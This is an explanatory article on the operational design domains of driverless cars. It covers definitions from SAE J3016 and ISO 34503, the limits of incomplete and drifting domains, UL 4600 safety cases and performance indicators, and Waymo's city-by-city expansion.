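# Incomplete, drifting and expanding operational design domains of driverless vehicles

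## What an operational design domain is and how it falls short of the road

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions that engineers design an automated driving system to handle, including locations, road types, weather, hours, speeds and traffic. A company that runs driverless cars writes these conditions down, tests the cars in them and commits to keeping the cars within them. Any claim that a driverless car is safe therefore applies only to the conditions in its ODD.

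Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, now carry paying passengers in American and Chinese cities, and their operators have expanded the ODDs city by city. The written ODD can miss conditions that the cars later meet. Streets and software can change after the service opens. An operator can also add places or weather for which it has little evidence.

### The definition

The usual definition comes from SAE International, a professional body of automotive and aerospace engineers, whose document J3016 also set out the levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the April 2021 edition of J3016, defines the ODD as the operating conditions for which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". It describes these conditions as "including, but not limited to"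 restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road features, so a developer who has covered all of these may still have others to consider.

An ODD belongs to an automated driving system (ADS), defined as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis (J3016, quoted in American National Standards Institute, 2018). That task covers steering, braking and responding to the road, but not choosing where to go. The term ADS applies to Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3, a person in the car must take over on request. A Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi's, has to reach a safe stop without human help, but only within its ODD. A Level 5 system would have no such limits, but nobody sells one.

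Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that J3016 defines neither "operating condition" nor "restriction". Shakeri also separates the ODD from its specification. The ODD is a region of possible conditions and may be infinite. The specification is a finite set of statements that marks out the region, such as "motorways only, no pedestrians, up to 60 km/h". Most problems with ODDs arise where the specification that regulators read is a bad description of the region that cars drive in.

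### An early example: Waymo's 2018 permit

California law has required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) since 2012 to regulate the testing and public use of autonomous vehicles on its roads. The DMV's rules for cars without a test driver took effect in April 2018, and that October it gave the first permit under them to Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

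Waymo (2018) announced that its permit allowed its cars to drive in parts of Mountain View, Sunnyvale, Los Altos, Los Altos Hills and Palo Alto, by day and night, in fog and light rain, on city streets, rural roads and highways with posted limits of up to 65 miles per hour. At first, Waymo planned to drive only on city streets in a limited territory. It would notify new towns and apply to the DMV before entering them.

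Waymo also described a fallback for situations the car's software could not interpret. The car would come to a safe stop, and the procedure included contacting support staff for help. This is an early form of remote assistance, in which people at a distance respond to queries sent by a vehicle without driving it.

As evidence, Waymo cited more than ten million autonomous miles on public roads in 25 cities, nearly seven billion simulated miles and its long familiarity with the area, where it has its headquarters. The announcement does not break these miles down by town or weather, so readers cannot tell how many of them the cars drove in fog. It also does not define "light rain" with a number. By contrast, the *OpenODD Concept Paper* from the Association for Standardization of Automation and Measuring Systems (ASAM), a standards group for automotive development tools, includes a sample rule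 that defines heavy rain as more than 5 millimetres an hour with drops larger than 1 millimetre. With a rule like this, a car could check for itself whether it was still inside its ODD.

### The written ODD and the actual conditions

People in the industry often say "ODD" when they mean the streets where the cars drive. ASAM considers this a misuse, because the ODD describes what the cars are intended to handle, which may differ from the conditions on those streets. The International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 34503 (2023) provides terms for this distinction.

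The target operational domain is the set of conditions in which people expect the system to operate, and the current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. In the Waymo example, the ODD included fog and light rain, while the target operational domain was five towns through a whole year, including winter storms. The current operational domain of one car might have been a downpour at dusk with a branch across the lane. The target domain is a forecast, so actual conditions can differ from it as well as from the ODD.

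These terms are not used consistently. FAME's *Operational design domain* (2025), an entry in a European vocabulary for automated mobility, lists the current and target operational domains as synonyms of the ODD, which erases the distinction between them. ISO 34503 is also unclear about how the domains relate. One passage states that the target domain is often larger than the ODD, but a later one states that the ODD of a system working in a target domain can generally be expected to contain all of that domain. The two passages are consistent only if the first describes common practice and the second describes an ideal.

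According to the ISO standard, no ODD definition will in practice cover everything in the target domain. ISO therefore asks for an objective boundary and for fallback manoeuvres when a vehicle crosses it. These manoeuvres depend on the vehicle detecting that it has crossed the boundary, but the standard leaves requirements for monitoring the ODD outside its scope. A car can detect heavy rain if it has a sensor and a threshold for it. It has neither for a condition that nobody thought of, so the software may carry on driving normally. The general fallback that Waymo described in 2018 catches some of these cases, but only if the software detects that something is unfamiliar. The software can also misread a strange scene with high confidence.

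### Why no list of conditions is complete

Part of the difficulty is that the number of possible combinations of conditions multiplies with each added attribute. In the slides *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs*, Shakeri (2024) gives a small example in which three road types and two times of day make six combinations. Ten attributes with five values each make 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625.

That many combinations would still be manageable for a large company. Waymo's seven billion simulated miles, spread evenly, would have come to about 700 miles for each combination. But twenty attributes give more than 95 trillion combinations, and the same miles would come to about twelve centimetres each. Engineers do not have to test all of these, because many combinations cannot occur and many attributes do not affect one another. They can also test pairs of values instead of full combinations, and ten attributes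 with five values each have only 1,125 such pairs. But testing pairs can miss a hazard that needs three or four conditions at once.

The other part of the difficulty is that someone has to think of the attributes. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) listed attributes from their experience with autonomous vehicle projects. Koopman introduced the list by remarking that validation takes far more than "geo-fencing", or drawing a boundary on a map. They started from 2017 guidance by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The guidance mentioned road types, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints". Koopman and Fratrik had found that these "other" constraints were numerous and hard to list without long experience.

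The table sets their eight groups of ODD factors beside Waymo's public summary of its 2018 permit.

| Factor | Examples from Koopman and Fratrik | Waymo's 2018 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | slope, curvature, friction, road roughness | no mention |
| Environment and weather | visibility, icing, glare, electromagnetic interference | day and night, fog, light rain |
| Infrastructure | lane markings, traffic lights, lanes that change direction by the hour | three road types, limits up to 65 mph |
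| Rules and customs | traffic law, social norms, signalling between road users | no mention |
| Differences between regions | blue stop signs, horizontal traffic signals | five named towns |
| Communications | bandwidth, delay, reliability | contact with support staff, no conditions on the link |
| Freshness of map data | construction zones, temporary rules for a hurricane evacuation | no mention |
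| Expected frequencies | rare but included events such as toll booths and police stops | no mention |

Because a blog post is a summary, Waymo's engineers may have considered a factor that it omits. The omission still shows how little a resident or city official can learn about an ODD from a public description.

Koopman and Fratrik call any such list "unlikely to be complete", their own included. They add three more lists, covering objects and events, the vehicle's own manoeuvres, and faults, and they want developers to either handle each combination across all four or declare it out of bounds. They warn against dismissing combinations as unlikely. Most human drivers will never see a situation that arises once in ten million miles, but a fleet that covers two million miles a week will meet it about every five weeks. They also warn that a combination can be dangerous even after engineers have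 dealt with each of its parts separately.

A stricter format for writing ODDs would not close the gap. ASAM argues that completeness only makes sense relative to a reference. A formal language can force the author to place every attribute in a chosen taxonomy either inside or outside the ODD, but it cannot supply attributes that the taxonomy lacks, and ASAM accepts that no taxonomy will ever have them all. The first full release of ASAM's format, *OpenODD* (2025), lets developers exchange ODDs in machine-readable form, which makes comparison easier but does not remove that limit.

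### What silence in the document means

Every written ODD leaves some conditions out, so readers need a rule for interpreting the omissions. Under the permissive reading, any condition the text doesn't mention is inside the ODD, and under the restrictive reading it is outside. In ASAM's example of a blank document, the system may drive in every condition in the taxonomy under the permissive reading and in none under the restrictive reading.

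What a driverless car must do depends on whether its ODD is read permissively or restrictively. Suppose an ODD does not mention funeral processions, which are on Koopman and Fratrik's lists of road users. Under the permissive reading, the car must cope with a procession, and the developer must provide evidence that it can. Under the restrictive reading, a procession takes the car out of its ODD, so the car must avoid it or stop safely. A service that follows the permissive reading runs almost everywhere, with little evidence that it can handle odd situations. A service that strictly followed the restrictive reading would stop so often that few people would ride in it.

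ASAM recommends the restrictive reading as the default. It cites a British project on test scenarios, which argues from J3016 that a developer is unlikely to have "specifically designed" a system for a feature that nobody foresaw, so an unforeseen feature must lie outside the ODD. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) also takes a restrictive approach and leaves permissive definitions aside for now. Permissive definitions are convenient for broad domains, but they admit absurd conditions. In ASAM's example, a permissive ODD that doesn't specify lane width admits a lane 1.5 metres wide, too narrow for an ordinary car.

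*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) proposes a compromise for farm machinery. An attribute that an operational design domain does not mention is outside it, but mentioning an attribute also includes all of its unmentioned sub-attributes. Under this rule, a road vehicle's domain that listed "junctions" would include every roundabout and five-way crossing. The documents would be shorter, but they might include conditions their writers had not considered.

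The restrictive reading, which treats any condition the ODD does not mention as outside it, is the better rule for assigning responsibility because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. It has less effect on how the car drives. A funeral procession may be outside the written ODD, but the car will not stop for that reason unless its software recognises processions or at least detects that it cannot interpret the scene. The company and the regulator also need to agree on this reading, because otherwise they can interpret the same omission differently and notice only after a crash.

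### Incompleteness, drift and expansion

An incomplete operational design domain has gaps from the day it is written. Waymo's 2018 summary included light rain but did not mention standing water on the road. After the rain stops, the weather fits the description, but a flooded underpass may still be impassable.

Drift happens later, even if the text of the ODD stays the same. Suppose that a city closes a lane for construction a month after the operator mapped the street. The street is still inside the boundary, but the map is out of date, and Koopman and Fratrik list "stale" map data among the faults. Software drifts too. After an update, the miles that supported the safety claim were driven by an earlier version of the system, so the operator needs re-validation, a new check that the claim still holds.

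Expanding an operational design domain is a deliberate decision. Waymo's 2018 permit covered five towns in Santa Clara County. Its later commercial authorisation, as California DMV described it, covered parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, which include none of those towns. The description of the weather also changed, from "fog and light rain" in Waymo's account to "rain and light fog" in the DMV's. Without measured thresholds, it is hard to tell whether the domain now included heavier rain and excluded heavier fog or whether the two writers had chosen different words.

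The three problems can make one another worse. An operator that expands to a new region brings a list of conditions drawn up elsewhere, which may omit horizontal traffic signals or unfamiliar road customs. Incompleteness requires searching for missing conditions and providing fallbacks that do not depend on the list, drift requires monitoring and re-validation, and expansion requires evidence before the decision to expand. Developers usually gather that evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They can attach safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim in the argument is false.

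### Who oversees driverless cars in the United States

Two California agencies divide authority over an ODD. The DMV issues a series of permits that set where and in what conditions a company may test or deploy driverless cars, and it can suspend those permits. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates passenger transport for hire and decides whether the same company may carry the public and charge fares.

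At the federal level, NHTSA regulates the vehicle by setting safety standards and investigating suspected defects. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its driving software must file a recall with the agency, even if it repairs every car overnight with an update. The recall puts the fault and the remedy on the public record. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate, independent agency, investigates selected crashes, determines their probable cause and issues recommendations, but it cannot force companies or regulators to follow them.

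## What UL 4600 requires when the declared domain is incomplete

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for the safety case of a vehicle that drives with no human supervision. Underwriters Laboratories (2020), a non-profit standards body, announced the first edition on 1 April 2020. According to the announcement, the standard sets no pass/fail criteria, no acceptable level of risk and no rules for road testing. Developers choose their own sensors, software and tests, and the requirements apply to their argument that the vehicle is safe.

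Work on UL 4600 began in April 2018, about a month after an Uber prototype struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. After Mike Wagner of Edge Case Research, an autonomous-vehicle safety company, gave a talk at a UL event, a standards manager at Underwriters Laboratories approached him about writing a standard. Philip Koopman, whose lists of ODD factors with Fratrik appear above, became the lead technical contributor. He was also Edge Case Research's chief technology officer. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the text drew hundreds of comments before it was approved by a panel of 31 experts, including members from Uber, Argo AI, Nissan, the Center for Auto Safety and the US Department of Transportation. Much of the public explanation of UL 4600 comes from Koopman, so it is a good guide to what the standard means but not an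 independent assessment of whether it works.

Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019) is a free draft nearly identical to the first edition. The second edition, Underwriters Laboratories' *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements for safety cases, hazards, sensors and assessment. The third edition, published in March 2023, added requirements for the safety case after an incident. It also added autonomous trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023).

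Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement, followed by a list of "prompt elements", which are hazards, conditions or pitfalls for the developer to consider, such as lightning striking a moving car or a black tyre tread on fresh black asphalt. The standard grades these elements as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that developers need to deal only with the ones that matter to their vehicle.

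The lists help teams find attributes they might not have thought to include in an ODD. A team that has only worked in California can learn from them about conditions it has never encountered. But the scope text of the third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), describes the lists as non-exhaustive and says design teams are expected to add to them. It also describes the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case.

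### Excluding a condition creates a duty

A developer may exclude a troublesome condition from its ODD, but the scope text in UL (2023) requires it to argue that the exclusion does not itself create unacceptable risk. In one of the standard's examples, the ODD excludes snow, but the safety case must still cover it because unforecast snow can fall during a trip. The developer might argue that the car can end the trip by stopping in its lane, and give evidence that snow is rare enough in the city where it operates for occasional stops to be acceptable. In another example, the ODD excludes unpaved roads without lane markings, and the developer relies on maps to keep its cars off them. It must also argue that it will quickly find paved roads that have lost their markings during resurfacing but still carry traffic.

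This rule differs from both ways of interpreting omissions in an ODD. Under the restrictive reading, which treats an unmentioned condition as outside the domain, a developer could leave out snow and not consider it further. UL 4600 still requires the developer to address snow, because the car may meet it anyway. The standard also does not presume orderly roads, so a developer whose cars need them must explicitly disclaim unstructured environments. UL's in-scope scenes include a building fire where a crowd and fire hoses fill the street while injured people try to hail robotaxis. The cars need not serve those people, but the developer must argue that the risk is acceptable despite such scenes.

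The snow argument depends on local weather, so an operator that moves from a desert city to one with long winters cannot reuse it. Snow also falls on a whole fleet at once. A hundred cars that stop in their lanes during the same hour can block a city's ambulances, whereas a hundred stops spread over a year probably would not. An average risk per mile does not reflect that difference, so the developer's argument should also address how many cars could stop at the same time.

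A developer also has to show that the car can recognise when it has left its ODD. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which calls ODD exits inevitable in an open environment, presents such an argument in goal structuring notation, a way of diagramming safety cases. The top claim is that the vehicle keeps to its ODD by monitoring conditions and responding to them. It is supported by claims that the car correctly measures each ODD attribute (here, road type and snowfall), compares the measurements with the permitted values and registers an exit. A further claim can cover the resulting minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a safer state such as a stop.

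Every claim in that argument refers to an attribute on the list. The diagram has a branch for snowfall but none for conditions that the written ODD neither includes nor excludes. A car could satisfy every claim and still drive into standing water. For such conditions, UL 4600 relies on measurements from the road.

### How a measurement can overturn a claim

A safety case is a tree of claims. In a set of slides, Koopman (2021) starts with the claim that the system avoids pedestrians. Three smaller claims support it: the system detects pedestrians, manoeuvres around those it detects and stops if it cannot. Tests, analysis and simulation provide the evidence for each.

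This evidence tends to have the same gaps as the ODD. Ryan and McDermid (2024) point out in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up* that a written domain rests on human understanding of how conditions vary, and that engineers then use it to shape data collection, testing and deployment. A condition left out of the written domain may therefore be missing from the training data and the tests as well, so the car could pass every test without being tested in that condition.

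UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators (SPIs) as a check on an incomplete declared domain. Clause 16.1.1.6.1 of the first edition defines them as performance metrics specifically related to safety. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, found that wording too loose because companies could attach the label to almost anything. They define an SPI as a measured value and a threshold, which are compared to support or falsify a particular claim in the safety case. Smooth cornering is usually a matter of comfort, so it does not qualify. Nor does the fact that one camera misses 1% of objects, until someone works out the highest miss rate at which the claim still holds, given the car's other sensors.

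Suppose a fleet drives 50,000 miles a week in one city. Its safety case claims that the cars encounter objects their software cannot classify at most once every 10,000 miles. When a car encounters one, it slows down and steers wide. The engineers estimate that one in 2,000 of these encounters ends in a collision, so the claim implies at most one such collision every 20 million miles.

The SPI is the weekly number of encounters. At the claimed rate the fleet should average five a week, and the engineers set the threshold at ten. If encounters are independent, the count will exceed ten by chance in about 1.4% of weeks, or roughly once every 73 weeks.

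One week the fleet records twelve encounters in 50,000 miles. All twelve cars slowed and steered wide, and nobody was hurt, but the count is over the threshold, so the claim no longer holds and the engineers must review it. Twelve encounters in 50,000 miles is about one every 4,200 miles, which by the engineers' own estimate means a collision every 8.3 million miles instead of every 20 million. The engineers can see this from one week's count, whereas at this fleet's mileage the first such collision would take more than three years on average.

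The review finds that nine of the twelve encounters happened on streets where a delivery company had just started using knee-high robots. The ODD did not include them because they did not exist when the operator wrote it. The operator can either retrain its software on images of the robots, keeping its cars off those streets in the meantime, or produce evidence that steering wide of a robot is harmless. Either way, it has to revise the safety case and state whether the robots are inside the ODD. Raising the threshold to fifteen would stop the alarm, but the operator would also have to change the estimate of one collision in 20 million miles, which depends on the old rate.

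The threshold affects how soon the operator learns of a problem. If the true rate doubled, the weekly count would still be ten or lower in 58% of weeks. A threshold of seven would catch the doubling in 78% of weeks but would raise a false alarm about every seven or eight weeks.

The count also covers only objects that the software marks as unknown. If it confidently labels a delivery robot as a rubbish bin, the count does not change. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), clause 8.4.1 of the voting draft requires developers to support their perception claims with at least the rates of missed objects and of "ghost" objects that are not there. A car cannot directly count the objects it has missed, so Koopman suggests using disagreement between sensors. If a car has three kinds of sensor and acts on the majority, the operator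 can count how often one disagrees with the other two and for what sort of object. The operator can also count objects whose label keeps changing from one class to another.

Rare events are harder to interpret. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows for one incident of a certain type in 100 million kilometres. A single incident may be the one allowed for, and only the history of the whole fleet can show whether it is part of a trend. If the claimed rate were correct, the chance of such an incident in the fleet's first five million kilometres would be about one in twenty. An incident that early therefore justifies an investigation but does not prove the claim wrong.

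### Counting surprises

An SPI for unclassifiable objects tracks a problem that somebody anticipated. UL 4600 also calls for metrics of how often the vehicles meet surprises, which Koopman describes as gaps in the requirements or things in the environment that the developers did not know about. An ordinary software bug is not a surprise, because the developers knew what the software should do. Not every disengagement, when a safety driver takes over or the system gives up control, is a surprise either, so someone has to investigate each one to see whether it came from a gap in the ODD description.

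Koopman takes the method from software engineering. For more than forty years, engineers have estimated how many bugs a program still contains from the rate at which testing finds new ones. If that rate falls from week to week, they can project the curve forward and decide when to release. A robotaxi developer can do the same with surprises. If they arrive every hour during testing, they will probably keep arriving every hour after launch. If they have become very rare, the developer can argue that the remaining risk from unknown conditions is low, provided it keeps counting them after launch and revises the safety case when a new surprise appears.

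The projection assumes that the cars keep driving in similar conditions. The imaginary fleet's count describes one city, and a second city may have surprises of its own. The operator could start a new count there, which works for common surprises but could take years for rare ones. As a rule of thumb, if a fleet drives *n* miles without an event, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n* per mile. To support a claim of fewer than one surprise in 10,000 miles, the fleet would need to drive 30,000 miles without one, which would take less than a week. A claim of fewer than one in ten million miles would require 30 million miles, which would take the same fleet more than eleven years.

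Surprises may also not become much less frequent as a fleet drives more miles. For example, two fleets might each meet one surprise per 1,000 miles, with engineers who fix each kind of surprise the first time it appears. If the first fleet faces ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 10,000 miles on average, its engineers will almost certainly have fixed them all after 100,000 miles. If the second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 million miles on average, its engineers will have fixed about 1,000 kinds after a million miles, and the surprise rate will have fallen by only 1%. The second fleet's surprises have what is called a heavy tail. The two fleets' records would look much the same over the first thousand miles or so.

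A surprise count does at least expose the second fleet eventually, because that fleet's rate of surprises does not fall. The metric is weaker when the total is already low, because a plain count does not distinguish an odd-looking trailer from a flooded underpass. Even at one surprise in a million miles, it matters a great deal which of the two the vehicle met.

Koopman's reply about new conditions is that the count also serves as a warning. He says a rising rate can mean that the vehicles have got worse at handling unknowns or that the outside world has changed, and in the second case the developer must update the ODD. This is a sound defence of using the metric for monitoring, but it does not help an operator decide whether to open in a new city, because the metric can only give that warning once the cars are there. In a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Selva Kumar (2024) identifies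 expanding ODDs and the continuous emergence of unknown hazardous scenarios as the main difficulties for monitoring. The thesis therefore combines SPIs based on UL 4600's principles with a separate technique for identifying hazardous scenarios.

The count also depends on how hard a company looks for surprises, as Koopman acknowledges. An operator that dismisses strange but harmless behaviour will record few surprises, and so will an operator whose cars rarely meet any. He therefore wants companies to investigate near misses and unexpected behaviour even when no harm follows. But an outsider who sees only the final rate cannot tell whether surprises were rare or dismissed.

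These numbers may also not track harm at all. TRL, a British transport research organisation, recommends combining collision statistics with leading indicators, which measure risky behaviour before a crash occurs and produce far more data than collisions do. But TRL cautions that nobody has yet established how leading indicators correlate with actual risk. The imaginary fleet's figure of one collision per 2,000 encounters was an estimate. If the true figure is one in 200, a fleet that never exceeds its threshold could still have ten times as many of these collisions as its safety case allows.

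### Changes to the vehicle and its surroundings

Under UL 4600, work on the safety case continues after launch. UL's scope text covers maintenance, updates and upgrades, as well as changes in the environment that may affect the ODD, such as new types of object or new behaviour by road users. The delivery robots are a change of this kind.

The claim tree helps developers work out what an update affects. In Koopman's example, a developer replaces the software that detects pedestrians. The claim that the car detects pedestrians then needs new evidence, while evidence about the brakes may still hold. Evidence that the car steers around pedestrians is less certain, because the steering software may have relied on the old detector reporting people at a certain distance. Finding these dependencies is the hard part of re-validation.

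*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* recommends that developers track and review every update to the written ODD and analyse its effect on safety. If an operator shortens "light rain" to "rain", every claim that assumed light rain needs new support.

### The comparison with ISO 21448

The international standard ISO 21448 also deals with unknown conditions. It covers the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, which concerns hazards caused by a design that is inadequate for the situation rather than by a fault. A working camera that cannot make out a white lorry against a bright sky is a SOTIF problem. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios and reduce the risk from them. They also search for unknown hazardous ones, by driving and simulation, until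 they can argue that few enough remain. The current edition, ISO (2022), extended coverage to all levels of driving automation and added a clause on the period after customers start using the function.

In the terms of SOTIF (ISO 21448), the delivery robots were an unknown scenario until the review identified them. UL 4600 also requires the operator to work out which claims in its safety case are false because of the robots. A developer can use conformity with ISO 21448 as part of its UL 4600 argument. Koopman describes SOTIF work as a cycle of driving, fixing and driving again. A heavy tail is a problem for that cycle too, because nobody can directly measure how many scenarios are still unknown.

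A condition that the ODD doesn't list can still be a known scenario. Engineers may know that cars meet funeral processions and still leave them out of the ODD, and SOTIF methods can deal with that scenario straight away. The delivery robots, by contrast, were both unlisted and unknown.

### What the assessor checks

UL 4600 requires an independent assessment. According to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and whether its parts connect. The developer's own experts carry out the detailed technical assessment. The assessor may be a company employee, although Koopman told Mobility Engineering that he encourages companies to hire an outside firm.

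The standard therefore leaves the most disputed number to the developer. UL's scope text lists the level of risk that society should accept among the legal and policy issues outside the standard. The imaginary operator could have claimed one unclassifiable object in 1,000 miles instead of one in 10,000, adjusted its collision estimate to match and set an easier threshold. An assessor could confirm that the claim, threshold and evidence were consistent, and could object if the resulting collision rate seemed indefensible, but the standard sets no maximum acceptable rate.

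Koopman defends the standard by arguing that developers have no freedom in how they describe their safety. A lax threshold has to appear in the safety case beside the claim it supports, where an assessor can challenge it. This is better than a bare assurance that the cars are safe, but its value depends on who the assessor is. The company does not have to publish its safety case, and Mobility Engineering reported that a company receives no special certificate and need not announce that it complies. City officials and passengers may therefore never learn what thresholds an operator chose.

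Lawmakers can fill some of these gaps. California has its own safety-case requirement for driverless cars. UL Standards & Engagement promotes UL 4600 as a tool for complying with the BUILD America 250 Act, a proposed federal law on driverless trucks. The bill would require manufacturers to make a safety case that a truck with an automated driving system is at least as safe as one without it, a benchmark that UL 4600 does not set.

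## Waymo's expansion from Phoenix to fifteen metropolitan areas

UL 4600 lets each developer choose its own threshold for acceptable risk. Waymo has applied its threshold to new places more often than any other American robotaxi company. In 2020 it ran one driverless service, around Phoenix, Arizona, and by November 2026 it ran services in fifteen metropolitan areas.

### The first five areas

Waymo started carrying passengers in the Phoenix suburbs in 2017, in Chrysler Pacifica minivans that usually had a trained employee at the wheel. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith et al., 2020) reports that Waymo was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week by early 2020, and that 5 to 10 per cent of them were driverless. By September 2020 its cars had covered more than 20 million self-driving miles on public roads, but only 74,000 of those without a human driver.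 Waymo opened its driverless service to the general public in the Phoenix area the same year.

Waymo expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). The move to San Francisco was a big change of domain, from wide suburban roads to steep, crowded streets. By January 2024 Waymo had replaced its minivans with electric Jaguar I-PACE cars. It entered Austin in March 2025 and Atlanta later that year, and in both cities passengers book its cars through Uber.

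### Ten more areas in 2026

On 18 November 2025 Waymo removed the safety drivers from its cars in Miami and announced in *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) that Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando would follow within weeks. Miami opened to the public early in 2026 and the other four in February, bringing the total to ten areas. Nashville opened in April, and three more cities in September brought the total to fourteen. Las Vegas became the fifteenth two weeks later.

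| Date | New places | What else was new |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | Phoenix suburbs | First passengers, then the first rides with nobody at the wheel |
| 2022 | San Francisco | Dense, hilly streets; Jaguar I-PACE cars |
| 2024–2025 | Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta | Booking through Uber in Austin and Atlanta |
| November 2025 | None | Freeways in some existing areas |
| January–April 2026 | Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando, Nashville | Invited riders only at first in the four cities opened in February |
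| 28 May 2026 | None | The Ojai, a van with Waymo's sixth-generation system, for selected riders in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles |
| August 2026 | None | Dallas and Houston open to everyone; the Ojai open to all riders in its first three cities |
| 1 September 2026 | Denver, San Diego, Tampa | Invited riders; only Ojais in Denver and San Diego |
| 14 September 2026 | Las Vegas | A fleet made up mainly of Ojais |
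| October 2026 | Nearly 250 square miles in five existing areas | San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa open to everyone; airport rides in San Antonio and Las Vegas |
| December 2026 | None | Riders aged 13 to 17 in six more cities, after Phoenix and Nashville |

Hours and weather hardly appear in the table because Waymo seldom mentions them when it opens a city. In July 2026 it said its service ran 24 hours a day in its established cities. *Ready to Ride* (2026), which announced the February launches, claimed that Waymo's technology copes with conditions ranging from midday sun to "sudden downpours" and "freezing temperatures". It gave no numerical limits for rain or temperature, and later that year Waymo had to pause service in some places because of flooded roads.

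The number of cities is also a poor measure of the domain's size. Waymo put its Las Vegas area at 24 square miles in October, while the Bay Area reached 350 square miles on 3 November, according to KALW's *Waymo expands service in South Bay* (2026). The October expansion, spread over about a week, added some ten times the Las Vegas service area across parts of Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area. Waymo did not publish the split between them. UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles* gives San Diego's original area as about 50 square miles, and The Korea Daily's *Waymo San Diego* (2026) reports growth of 80 per cent, which implies a gain of about 40 square miles.

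Ridership grew even faster than the service area. Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, more than 400,000 in February 2026 and more than 500,000 later that year. Its goal was a million a week by the end of 2026. Estimates of its fleet in mid-2026 range from 3,500 to 4,000 vehicles, and dpa-AFX (2026) put it above 4,000 after the September launches.

Waymo also plans to operate abroad. In 2025 it intended to start in London in 2026, but in autumn 2026 it was still planning its London and Munich services and arranging insurance and claims handling for them with Allianz Partners. It has since announced plans for Singapore, Toronto and Madrid, with first riders in Toronto planned for 2028. Unlike the fifteen American areas, London would require Waymo's vehicles to drive on the left.

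### How Waymo enters a city

People first drive the cars by hand and map the streets. The software then drives with a specialist aboard, Waymo's term for an employee who can take over. Meanwhile, the company compares the software's driving with what it calls a proven baseline and adjusts the software for any local peculiarities it finds. It says these peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city".

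Next, Waymo removes the specialist, and for a while only employees can ride. It then invites members of the public from a list of people who have downloaded the app, and finally lets anyone hail a car. After that, Waymo often enlarges the area or adds an airport. Freeways go through a similar sequence. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone in August 2026, it described driverless testing on the city's freeways as the final step before offering those routes to the public.

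Webb and colleagues call this approach "purposeful gradualism". Its main advantage is that a mistake does less harm in a small fleet. Suppose a new version of the software has a flaw that injures someone once every 500,000 miles. In a new city where the cars drive 50,000 miles a week, the first injury would come after ten weeks on average, and engineers might notice near misses before then. Waymo's whole fleet drove roughly four million miles a week in the first half of 2026, judging by the totals it published in February and September. If Waymo gave the same software to every car at once, it could expect about eight injuries in the first week.

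### Who approves a launch

Waymo has published two accounts of how it decides that a launch is safe enough. In the first, from 2020, Webb and colleagues state that each new software version, major hardware change, "significant" expansion of the ODD and removal of the person at the wheel needs its own readiness determination. They do not define "significant", so outsiders cannot tell whether adding about 40 square miles in San Diego required a determination.

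The second account, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), lists twelve criteria. Some concern processes, such as whether engineers have finished analysing the system's hazards and whether teams resolve known risks on time. Others concern the driving itself. One compares the software with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver in conflicts that other road users cause, and another sets targets for how often cars stop improperly or become stranded. The remaining criteria include cybersecurity, traffic rules, the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, and monitoring after launch.

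The criterion for predicted collisions depends on data from the stage with specialists aboard. Whenever a specialist takes over, Waymo simulates what would have happened if the software had kept driving, including how other road users would have reacted. It estimates the severity of any simulated collisions and adds them to the real ones to predict a collision rate per million miles for a car with no specialist. It compares this rate with a human benchmark adjusted to the conditions. The method can draw on far more driving than the company has done without people aboard, but Webb and colleagues acknowledge that both the simulated reactions and the human benchmark are uncertain.

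The owner of each criterion writes a report on the release under review. A steering committee of senior managers weighs the twelve reports together and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which in 2020 consisted of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, makes the final decision. The board approves the targets before the review begins, which makes it harder to relax them after a disappointing result.

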